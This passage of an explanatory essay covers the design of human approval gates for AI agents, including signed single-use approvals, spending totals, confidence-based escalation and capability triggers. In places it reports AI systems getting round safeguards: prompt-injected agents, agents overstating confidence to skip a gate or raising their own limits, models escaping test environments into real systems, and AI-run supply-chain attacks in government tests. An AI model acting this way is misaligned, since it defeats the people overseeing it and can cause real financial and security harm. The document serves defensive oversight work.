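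A random number alone does not make an approval single-use. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a specification from the Chinese company Havenlon, explains that two servers could receive the same approval at the same moment, each find the number valid, and both pay. To prevent this, all the servers must rely on one record of whether the approval is unused, used, expired or revoked. The first request to change that record from "unused" to "used" succeeds, and every later one fails. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues sent 32 requests at once for the same approval, and exactly one succeeded. They kept the record in the memory of a single program, which is enough to show that the rule works as specified, but a bank would have to maintain the same record across many machines.

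An expiry time limits how long an unused approval stays available. It should roughly match how long a legitimate answer takes to arrive. Temoshok and colleagues apply this idea to account recovery codes. A code sent by text message may last at most 10 minutes, one sent by email 24 hours, and one posted within the contiguous United States 21 days. A request that reaches the director's phone in seconds can expire within minutes, as long as the director is awake to answer it.

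*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) combines these mechanisms. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is a work in progress, not a standard, and this version expires in January 2027.

In Schrock's example, an agent proposes a $2.4 million bank transfer that two people must approve. The request expires after 15 minutes. An approver signs it about three and a half minutes after it is issued, using a key on their own device, and the transfer goes through 22 seconds later. The signature covers the exact transfer, the version of the company's rules, a random number and the expiry time. The signing and the payment must both happen within the 15 minutes, because if the system checked the time only at signing, an approved payment could sit in a queue for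 days and still go out.

A refusal is also final, so the agent cannot keep resubmitting a refused request until somebody gives in. It could still open a new request for the same transfer, so a service would also need to recognise repeated requests.

After the payment, the system issues a receipt containing the action, the signatures and the record of use. Schrock argues that the OAuth step-up protocol can demand a fresh login but leaves no lasting record of what the person approved. An auditor can check a receipt without contacting the company that ran the approval system. But the receipt shows only that the approval was valid at the time of payment, so it would still pass the check if the company revoked the approver's key an hour later. Before it pays, a service must check the live record as well as the signed documents, to make sure nobody has already used the approval.

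### When the payment changes after the approval

At 11:00 the finance director approves a $500,000 payment to Vendor X, whose bank account ends in 4417. At 11:20 a clerk, deceived by a forged email, changes Vendor X's account in the company's records to one ending in 9902. At 11:30 the purchasing agent sends the payment.

The result depends on what the director signed. If the approval lists only "Vendor X, $500,000" and the payment software looks up the account at 11:30, the supplier and the amount both match, and the money goes to the fraudster. The approval is 30 minutes old and has not been used before, so neither a one-hour expiry nor a single-use rule would stop the payment.

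Wu and colleagues prevent this by requiring every detail that affects the action, including a payment's account number, to have a definite value before anyone approves it. Software then computes a short fingerprint of the complete payment, and the approval contains that fingerprint. When the agent sends the payment at 11:30, the service computes the fingerprint again. The new account number produces a different fingerprint, so the service rejects the payment and the director has to look at it again.

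The service must also check that the facts behind the authorisation still hold. In the specification's example, an agent wants to send 7,500 USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, from a company's treasury. The company's basic rules cap such transfers at 10,000, and a stricter operating rule caps them at 9,000. The service needs evidence that the recipient is on an approved list, that the account holds enough money, and that the required people have agreed. It checks all of this when it authorises the transfer and again when the agent tries to carry it out. If the approval has expired or the company has changed its rules in between, the transfer fails.

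Even after this second check, someone could change the account number before the service pays. The service therefore has to check the number, mark the approval as used and make the payment in one indivisible step. One way to do this is to let the payment go through only if the supplier's record is still the version that the service checked.

This is feasible when the records and the money are in one database, but a company cannot lock its bank's systems while it checks its own. Schrock recommends that the system that carries out the action, here the bank's payment system, verify the approval itself. A weaker arrangement puts the check in software between the agent and the bank. It still offers good protection against a mistaken or hijacked agent, but anyone who controls that software can bypass it.

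The strict conditions in Wu and colleagues' example would cause trouble on a busy account. They tie the authorisation to the account's exact balance and to a particular version of the ledger. Any other payment in the meantime would change both, and the transfer would fail even if the account still held plenty of money. The specification would then require a new decision rather than a refusal. Because people approve the transfer itself, their approval could apparently count in the new decision, and software could repeat the other checks without involving anyone. Under a sensible policy, the director would have to confirm again if the account number changed or the price rose, but not if the balance fell and still covered the payment.

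The evidence for the design is limited. The design behaved as specified in 34 fixed cases and 15 tests of how approvals expire, get revoked or run out, but these were all based on one invented kind of transfer. It also cannot establish that the records are true. If the forged email had arrived at 10:40, the director would have approved the fraudster's account and every later check would have passed.

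### One action, a plan, a budget or a session

An approval does not have to cover just one action. The table compares four scopes, using the purchasing agent as the example.

| Scope | What the person agrees to | What ends it | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Pay $500,000 to Vendor X, account ending 4417 | Use, refusal or expiry | Make that payment |
| A plan | Pay these twelve invoices in this order | Completion or expiry | Make the listed payments after circumstances have changed |
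| A budget with an end date | Spend up to $50,000 with approved suppliers by 31 December | The total or the date | Waste what is left of the budget |
| A session | Use the payment system on my behalf | Logout, timeout or revocation | Anything the login permits, as often as it can |

Approving each action separately gives the tightest control. Schrock ties each approval to a single action, as do Wu and colleagues, who leave approvals for sets of actions to a future extension. The drawback is that an agent paying hundreds of invoices would have to request hundreds of approvals.

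Approving a plan reduces the number of confirmations without giving up much control, provided the agent can fill in all the details beforehand, as it can for twelve invoices that have already arrived. But if the plan is to collect quotes and pay the cheapest supplier, the director approves only a method of choosing the payee, and a manipulated quote could decide who gets the money. The control a plan gives also depends on how closely people read it.

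A budget suits work that nobody can list in advance. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement called a mandate, which a person signs with a passkey, a login key unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that still need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Routine requests go through on the mandate alone. For a reserved action, the approver receives a summary on their own device and signs for that action only, and nobody can replay the signature. Each request is marked so the service can tell whether a person approved that specific action.

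The mandate handles overnight work better than a login session does, because its limits are tied to the task and don't depend on whether the employee is still at the keyboard. If a task moves from an employee's laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new credential that lasts only for that task. The new mandate can be narrower than the original but not wider, and it cannot expire later than the original. The company can also revoke the permission early.

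Ganesan has not yet built a full version of the system or studied how people use it, and does not recommend how long a mandate should last. The paper also does not describe a running total of payments, which is needed to limit overall spending. An agent limited to $9,000 per payment can still spend $900,000 in a hundred payments. To cap total spending at $50,000, the service must subtract each payment from the remaining budget in the same indivisible step that sends the money. Otherwise, two simultaneous payments could each fit within the remaining budget but together exceed it.

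Permission that lasts a whole session is the easiest kind to use, but also the most useful to an attacker who steals it. Ganesan describes the Shai-Hulud worm, malware that stole software developers' publishing tokens and used them to insert copies of itself into the packages those developers maintained. The tokens were long-lived and worked from any machine. Ganesan expects that requiring a fresh approval for every publication would have blocked the worm, but this is a judgement based on the design and has not been tested.

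A company can combine these scopes. The purchasing agent could have a monthly budget for small orders from known suppliers, while the $500,000 payment would need its own approval.

### A key left in the switch

A physical act can also create a standing permission if nobody undoes it. In 2017, the Triton malware attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Such controllers shut a plant down in an emergency. Each had a physical key on its front panel that blocked changes to its programming in the "run" position and allowed them in the "program" position.

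Andrew Kling, director of cybersecurity at the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, said that the key had been left in the program position, according to Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018). The manufacturer had an interest in blaming its customer, but a US government advisory, ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, also states that the malware only worked with the switch in that position. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) mentions another weakness, a vulnerability that Schneider Electric later fixed, and reports that the plant shut itself down safely because bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that the controllers detected.

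Someone had turned the key by hand, presumably for legitimate work. Software could not have turned it, so turning it was a sound physical confirmation. But the permission remained in effect after the work ended, and the attackers could use it without touching the key.

Schneider Electric advised its customers to turn the switch back to "run" after programming and take the key out. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on a further recommendation that operators' screens show an alarm whenever the switch is in the program position. The FBI later repeated this recommendation and also advised plants to audit their keys regularly.

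A button press is safer than a key switch in this respect, because nobody can forget to undo it. But a company loses that advantage if one touch of a security key approves everything an agent does for the next eight hours. If the company needs such a mode, it should turn off automatically, and the approver should be able to see that the agent is acting without further approval the whole time the mode is on.

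## Choosing triggers by what is at stake

If each confirmation covers one action and then lapses, the company has to choose a trigger that determines which actions require one. A purchasing agent might have to stop at any payment above a fixed amount, but the company still needs a reason to set that amount at $1,000 rather than $100,000. A natural way to start is to compare the burden of asking with the loss that asking prevents.

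### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong, and L the loss if it goes ahead anyway. An agent that acts without asking loses pL on average. Asking costs c, which covers the approver's time and the delay. It does not remove the risk, because approvers miss things. If d is the detection rate, the share of dangerous requests that the approver refuses, then a wrong action still gets through with probability p(1 − d). Asking therefore costs c + p(1 − d)L on average, and it is the cheaper choice when

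c + p(1 − d)L < pL, or more simply, pdL > c.

The left side, pdL, is the average loss the approver prevents. With a perfect approver, d equals 1 and the condition becomes p > c/L. Since the agent's chance of being right is 1 − p, it should act alone only when that chance exceeds 1 − c/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost if the agent's confidence is accurate. With an imperfect approver, the threshold drops to 1 − c/(dL) because asking then prevents less loss on average.

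The table shows this calculation for a $100 refund and for the $500,000 payment to Vendor X. The two amounts come from the examples, and the other inputs are assumptions, including that a mistake loses the whole sum. The 65% detection rate is roughly the share of dangerous requests that experienced cryptocurrency users refused on a normal wallet screen in Qin and Duan's experiment.

| | Refund | Supplier payment |
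|---|---|---|
| Loss if wrong (L) | $100 | $500,000 |
| Chance of being wrong (p), assumed | 2% | 0.5% |
| Cost of asking (c), assumed | $5 | $50 |
| Detection rate (d), assumed | 65% | 65% |
| Loss prevented on average (pdL) | $1.30 | $1,625 |
| Cheaper choice | Act | Ask |
| Confidence needed to act alone | 92.3% | 99.98% |

Across a thousand refunds, the company would spend $5,000 on questions to save $1,300. Asking about the payment would save money even if the finance director caught only one wrong payment in 40, so that conclusion hardly depends on the assumptions. The conclusion about refunds is less secure, because asking would save money there too if the agent got more than about 8% of them wrong.

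The formula leaves out the approver's other possible mistake, refusing a good request. If the approver does this with probability f, and each wrongful refusal costs M in late fees or lost customers, asking is worthwhile only when pdL > c + (1 − p)fM. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a related rule, under which an agent should hand its task to a stronger model when its confidence falls below q − c/L. Here q is the chance that the stronger model gets the task right. An agent that gets 98% of refunds right should therefore never pass them to a model that gets 95% right, even if the help is free. A person who redoes an agent's work can also make it worse if they are right less often than the agent.

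Of the four quantities, c is the easiest to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly pay, although this leaves out any harm from the delay. The detection rate is harder to measure because it falls as requests accumulate.

If the approver has time for only some of the requests, the company also has to rank them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the ranking should consider whether a reviewer can do anything about an error, as well as how likely and how serious it is. An approver who cannot read a software release adds little by looking at it, however risky it is. The paper's evidence is modest. When a fifth of the outputs could be reviewed, its method and a ranking by risk alone led to nearly the same exposure to wrong answers. Its method did better on a second measure, but that measure depended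 on assumptions about which errors a reviewer could fix.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

The rule needs an estimate of p for every action, and one possible source is the agent itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well language models make this decision. They used records of choices people had made to test eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set of choices, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, served as a side check.

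In each case the model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. The prompt stated how reliable such a prediction was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. By varying that figure, the researchers estimated each model's own threshold, the accuracy at which it passed the decision to a person half the time.

The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so the last two would hand over most decisions even if they were certain to be right. Model size did not predict the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points higher than that of the larger GPT-5-mini, but in the Qwen family the larger model had the higher threshold.

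The models were not told how bad an error would be compared with asking a question, so no single threshold was correct in this test. If an error is four times as bad as a question, the best threshold is 75%, which makes GPT-5-mini's 22 points too low and Llama 4 Maverick's, at 92%, 17 points too high. GPT-5-mini's threshold would suit work where an error is about twice as bad as a question, and GPT-5-nano's would suit a ratio of about eleven. In the table above, the ratio is 20 for the refund and 10,000 for the payment, so a model with one fixed threshold will handle at least one of them badly.

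The models also misjudged their own accuracy. When the researchers removed the reliability figure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close, at 80% against a true 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on comments. Such errors matter more as the stakes rise. With a perfect approver, an agent should be 99.99% confident before it makes the $500,000 payment without asking. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by one percentage point would go ahead when its true chance of being right is 98.99%, accepting an average loss of about $5,050 to save the $50 cost of asking.

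DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the models' choices. They told the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as asking, let them reason more before answering, or did both. The table shows the share of cases in which the model made the lower-cost choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
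| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to calculate the expected cost from the reliability figure in the prompt. It then chose correctly almost every time, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on the film task, which was not in its training. But when the researchers removed the reliability figure, the model made up a number, usually between 75% and 85%, and used that instead. At a cost ratio of 4, its score dropped to between 48% and 68%.

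So a small model can learn the formula, but a trustworthy value for p has to come from elsewhere, such as the company's records of how often similar payments turned out wrong. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may judge their own accuracy better. That would not remove the security problem, because an agent deceived by a prompt injection may be sincerely confident that a fraudulent payment is correct, and one trying to avoid a gate can overstate its confidence.

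Current designs mix the agent's judgement with fixed rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, has the agent ask a person when its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol with similar triggers and illustrates it with an agent that repairs a faulty web service. When the agent cannot tell which of two configuration files is in use, its confidence falls below 80% and it asks an engineer. Later, it must ask again before restarting the production servers, however confident it is, because a predefined list marks restarts as critical.

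Only the list would restrain a hijacked agent, and only if software outside the agent enforces it. A company can safely let an agent ask more often than the rules require, since the burden of a needless question is c. It should not let the agent skip a required question, however confident the agent is.

### What the average leaves out

The formula partly accounts for irreversibility through L, because a mistake that someone can undo causes less loss. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. *POLAR* (2026) uses finer grades. It distinguishes actions that have an exact inverse, actions that can be compensated for at a loss (as when a supplier takes goods back for a fee), and actions that are reversible only while some condition holds, such as until a cancellation deadline passes. It gives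 no credit for reversibility to actions that use something up or have effects outside the system, such as sending an email that has reached a customer.

The same action can need a different grade in different circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, ran controlled experiments with files, databases and version-control software, and found that recovery depended on whether anyone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. Deleting a database is a nuisance if there is a current backup, but it can put a company out of business if there isn't.

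Irreversibility also matters for reasons that a larger L does not capture. The company can still notice and undo a reversible mistake, and it learns something about how often the agent errs. A confirmation before an irreversible action is the last chance to prevent a mistake. When p is uncertain, that is a reason to ask even if the estimates come out slightly against it.

The company that sets the trigger may count only its own losses and leave out harm to third parties. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent is about to send a customer file to a contractor, with a one in 10,000 chance that it is the wrong file. Asking costs $10, and the approver again catches 65% of errors. If a leak would cost the company $20,000, asking prevents an average of $1.30 in losses, so the company would skip it. If the leak would also cost customers $400,000, asking prevents an average of $27.30 and is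 worthwhile. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with an economic model of agents that operate people's online accounts. The agent's provider does not bear all the costs that automation creates for the platform and other users, so it invests too little in safety. Letting the provider or its customer set the trigger has the same weakness, so outsiders have a reason to want some triggers fixed by law.

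Comparing the cost of asking with the average loss it prevents is less reliable when losses are rare but enormous. A maintenance command might have a one in 100,000 chance of destroying records worth $2 million. An approver who catches 65% of errors would prevent only $13 of loss on average, so a question that costs $50 would not be worth asking. But if the company is worth $1.5 million, the loss would bankrupt it, and savings on other occasions could not make up for that. No one can know the chance of error that precisely, either. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n runs without an error, so it would take around 300,000 clean runs to show that the chance was below one in 100,000. If the chance is really one in 10,000, asking prevents $130 of loss on average and is worth the $50.

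Splitting a large action into many small ones defeats a trigger that checks each action separately, just as it defeats a mandate that caps only single payments. The cost rule fails to account for this when it treats errors in different payments as independent. At an error rate of 2%, 5,000 ordinary refunds of $100 produce about a hundred mistakes and a loss of about $10,000, while asking about each refund would cost $25,000. But if somebody has taken over the agent, all 5,000 refunds can be wrong at once, and the loss is $500,000.

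The remedy is for the service to keep a running total of what the agent has spent since a person last confirmed a payment, and to require a fresh physical confirmation before any payment that would take the total past the limit.

The company also has to choose which payments to add together. A total for each payee catches instalments to one fraudster but misses payments spread among fifty, so the company needs an overall total as well. Both totals should include payments by every agent that can draw on the account. They should also cover a rolling period, because if a daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after. For deletions or outgoing messages, the service can count items instead of dollars.

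*POLAR* applies a similar idea to a whole sequence of tool calls. It calculates the cumulative loss that would remain after trying to reverse them, and has a separate hard gate. A spending total is cruder. It would not change if an agent read a customer list and then emailed it to a stranger, because neither step spends money.

### Who classifies the actions

Somebody has to decide which actions are irreversible, sensitive or dangerous. People agree much better on some of these judgements than on others.

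Yan asked three people to label 120 tools by what each one does, such as read, delete, send or spend. Their agreement was .88 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed about equally well on whether a tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. They saw only each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and did not run the tools. The figure therefore measures how consistently people read descriptions, and a misleading description would mislead all three.

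In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded. Each reviewer sorted 125 actions of a coding agent into those that are safe, those that need approval and those that the system should block. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

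The two figures do not fairly compare kinds of judgement, because one comes from people who shared a set of definitions and the other from simulated characters with deliberately different attitudes to risk, working on actions chosen to be difficult. The contrast is still plausible, since whether a command deletes files is mostly a matter of fact, while whether the deletion is too risky to run without a person seeing it depends on how much risk the company will accept. A sensible trigger therefore uses the kind of action and its size, and a named person in the company sets the limits.

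Automated classifiers can do part of the sorting. Yan had a language model label tools so that software could apply a user's rules, and then simulated a ban on each category of action. The model let through 14% of the tools in the banned category and stopped 4% of the others. Sending its uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because it assigned many wrong labels with high confidence. It also labeled tools rather than individual calls, so a payment tool gets the same label whether it sends $100 or $500,000. The software has to get the amount from the call itself.

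The labels that come with tools are no safer to rely on. Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools by reversibility in a draft registry, and the tools' own labels differed from the registry's grades for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Those grades are open to dispute too. Of 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved, only 75 matched the registry's.

The finer grades helped in tests. On recorded runs that contained attacks, a guard built on them paused the relevant action for approval in all 29 cases the researchers could attribute, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separated reading from writing. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

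Risk scores did worse on Turan's difficult actions. To let no dangerous action through, the model that scored them also had to send almost every safe action to a person. Turan had set the penalty for letting through a forbidden action at 50 times the penalty for a needless question, so asking about nearly everything gave the lowest total penalty. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the result.

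### Triggers that the law fixes

European payment law has used triggers of this kind for years. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer who makes an electronic payment must normally prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, have, or are. For online payments, the supplementary Delegated Regulation 2018/389 ties the resulting code to the exact amount and payee. The customer must see both, and any change to either makes the code invalid.

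The regulation also lets payment providers skip this step for some payments. One exemption covers online payments of up to €30. To prevent people from splitting a large payment into small ones, the exemption stops applying once such payments total more than €100, or after five in a row, since the customer last authenticated fully, depending on which limit the provider uses. Another exemption covers larger payments that the provider's own analysis rates as low-risk. The maximum amount depends on the provider's fraud rate, which is the share of its online payments of that type, by value, that are fraudulent.

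| Largest payment exempt | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

This is close to the cost rule, with the size of the payment standing in for L and the provider's fraud record for p. Multiplying the two gives a rough average loss, at the highest permitted fraud rate, of 13 cents for a €100 card payment, 15 cents for €250 and 5 cents for €500. The law is therefore stricter for €500 payments than a constant average loss would require. A provider whose fraud rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters loses the exemption. Because p is estimated from measured fraud, neither the customer's software nor an agent can lower it by persuasion.

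A $500,000 payment is far above these ceilings but may still be exempt. The regulation separately exempts payments that companies make through dedicated corporate systems, if the national regulator accepts those systems as equally secure. A purchasing agent could operate inside such a system without anyone confirming individual payments, so a company cannot assume that the law will require confirmation.

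*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on a replacement directive and regulation on 29 October by 27 votes to none. The European Parliament still had to hold its second reading, and neither was law as of early November. The 2018 figures apply until the new rules take effect.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains a trigger for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a list, that applies regardless of any amount or error rate. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each of them independently caught 65% of false matches, together they would catch about 88%. Separate checks matter because the second person would add nothing if both relied on the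 same misleading screen, as the three signers at Bybit did.

The article makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm, if EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems to December 2027 at the latest. A company should check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

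### Military force

Some commitments on military force are written policies, and others are statements by leaders and officials. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to confirm each target. A commander who approves the mission and its limits may have exercised enough judgement, even if the weapon later selects targets by itself.

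Statements on nuclear weapons are more definite. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports. A US national security memorandum had already prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures.

Two years later, President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from his CNBC interview. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would leave minor operations to machines.

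China's public account was more general. According to a Russian-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding on military decisions would work.

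In the same week, the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the countries did agree to open a path towards some international agreement, and that most of them wanted it to be legally binding.

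A rule that requires a person regardless of c can contradict the cost rule. Suppose an operator has five seconds to confirm that a system should intercept an incoming missile. The operator can check almost nothing in that time, so d is close to zero, while c includes the chance that the missile arrives before the operator responds. The cost rule would leave the interception to the machine. It would also drop the second reviewer of a face match if the first reviewer were accurate enough.

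The reasons for requiring a person's confirmation anyway lie outside the formula. One is that somebody should answer for a decision to kill or detain, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Another is that whoever estimates p and L may not be trustworthy. A government that wants to act quickly can choose low values for both, and outsiders cannot easily prove it wrong, but they can more easily check whether a signed confirmation exists. These reasons are weaker for a supplier payment, because money can usually compensate for the loss and the company that sets the limit bears most of it.

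A rule that requires human involvement is only as strict as its definition of involvement. Under a loose definition, a general who approves an operation on Monday is involved in a strike that a machine selects on Friday. If governments mean that a person must confirm the strike itself, they have to specify what that person sees, how recent the confirmation must be, and what happens if no one confirms.

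## Choosing triggers by what the system can do

A payment limit stays the same when a company replaces the model behind its purchasing agent, even if the new model can do far more with the same permissions. A capability trigger covers that case by requiring a confirmation when an agent's abilities or reach are about to change, regardless of the action's monetary value. For example, editing the file that holds the payment limit spends no money, but an agent that raises the limit from $10,000 to $10 million can then make almost all its later payments without confirmation.

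### Four effects of rising capability

More capable agents tend to make fewer mistakes per action. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports results for the hardest tasks its staff gave to Claude Code, its coding agent. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on these tasks doubled, while the number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Coding is a favourable case, though. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that software can check code and that errors in it surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to check it. They also distinguish being able to do a task from doing it reliably every time.

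A more capable agent can do more damage with the same access. With one employee's password, a weak model might read a mailbox, while a strong one might get from the mailbox to the payment system.

A more capable system is also more likely to get around a software-only gate by finding a flaw in the program that enforces it or a credential that bypasses it.

Finally, people find a more capable system's requests harder to judge. A finance director can compare one invoice with one order, but can't check a plan to renegotiate 300 supplier contracts. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. It suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

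The table adds these effects one at a time to the $500,000 payment. The starting figures are the ones used earlier for the cost rule, and the changes are invented.

| Change, added to those above it | Average loss with no gate | Loss the gate prevents | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2,500 | $1,625 | $875 |
| Error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | $500 | $325 | $175 |
| Possible loss rises from $500,000 to $5 million | $5,000 | $3,250 | $1,750 |
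| Agent gets round the gate in half the bad cases | $5,000 | $1,625 | $3,375 |
| Approver catches 10% of dangerous requests, not 65% | $5,000 | $250 | $4,750 |

A system should need fewer confirmations if it makes fewer errors, but more if it can cause larger losses. In the bottom two rows of the table, the gate looks less worthwhile under the cost rule because it prevents less, yet the remaining loss is the highest. Sending more requests through the same gate would achieve little there, so the company needs a stronger gate, with a trusted device and requests that the approver can check.

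### What recent tests and incidents add

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

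AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The published results also do not measure how well an approval gate withstands an attack. They matter here because a model that can take over a company's network can probably also take over approval software running on an ordinary server in that network. The $168 cost is trivial compared with a $500,000 payment.

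AISI separately tested whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, without authorisation. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of the simulations, and AISI found the behaviour more frequent than in earlier OpenAI models (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The simulations touched no real systems. The increase over earlier models is more informative than the rate itself, which depends heavily on the situations the testers chose and so does not predict how often a purchasing agent would misbehave.

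Agents have also left test environments and reached real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI attributed a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, to one of its own models. A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its closed test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

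Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model did so and then gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems. Each time, the model's task was to break into a fictional target in a security exercise, so the incidents are better evidence that a boundary can hold tens of thousands of times and then fail than they are about agents that pay invoices. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the European Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

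### Events that change what an agent can do

A company can use a capability trigger without measuring the model's abilities. It can list events that extend what the agent can do, and have a program outside the agent watch for them.

One trigger is the first use of a new tool. A server can add tools to the list it offers, so a purchasing agent that could only read supplier records on Monday might be able to edit suppliers' bank details on Tuesday. The program that passes on the agent's calls can hold any call to a tool that isn't on the approved list until a person approves the tool. It should treat a tool whose description or inputs have changed as new. Approving a tool does not approve everything the agent might do with it, so payments made through it must still be checked against the usual limit.

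Another trigger is a request for wider permissions. The agent may need them only for a minor task, but it will usually still have them afterwards. MCP's procedure for obtaining a wider scope is a convenient place to require confirmation. Confirmation at that point would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent used a token it had found. A service can catch some of these cases by holding a request when the software sending it has never used that token before.

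Changes to the agent's own rules or monitoring most need a physical confirmation. If an agent can raise its spending limit, remove an entry from the list of critical actions or turn off the log, it can disable all the other triggers. Such changes are rare, and most can be described in a line or two ("raise payment limit from $10,000 to $10 million"). The approver should be whoever is responsible for the controls, not someone with a reason to loosen them, such as a finance director who wants invoices paid faster.

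Launching other agents multiplies what one agent can do. Ten copies with a budget of $50,000 each can spend $500,000 without any copy exceeding its limit. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents may acquire capabilities that no single agent has and nobody approved. But coding agents start helpers routinely, and people would find it intolerable to confirm each one. A better rule is to cap how many run at once and require confirmation to exceed the cap or to give a helper any permission its parent lacks. Training runs are less common and more consequential, because they can produce a new or altered model. Before one starts, a person should confirm its purpose, its data and how much computing power it may use.

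### Whether approval carries over to a new version

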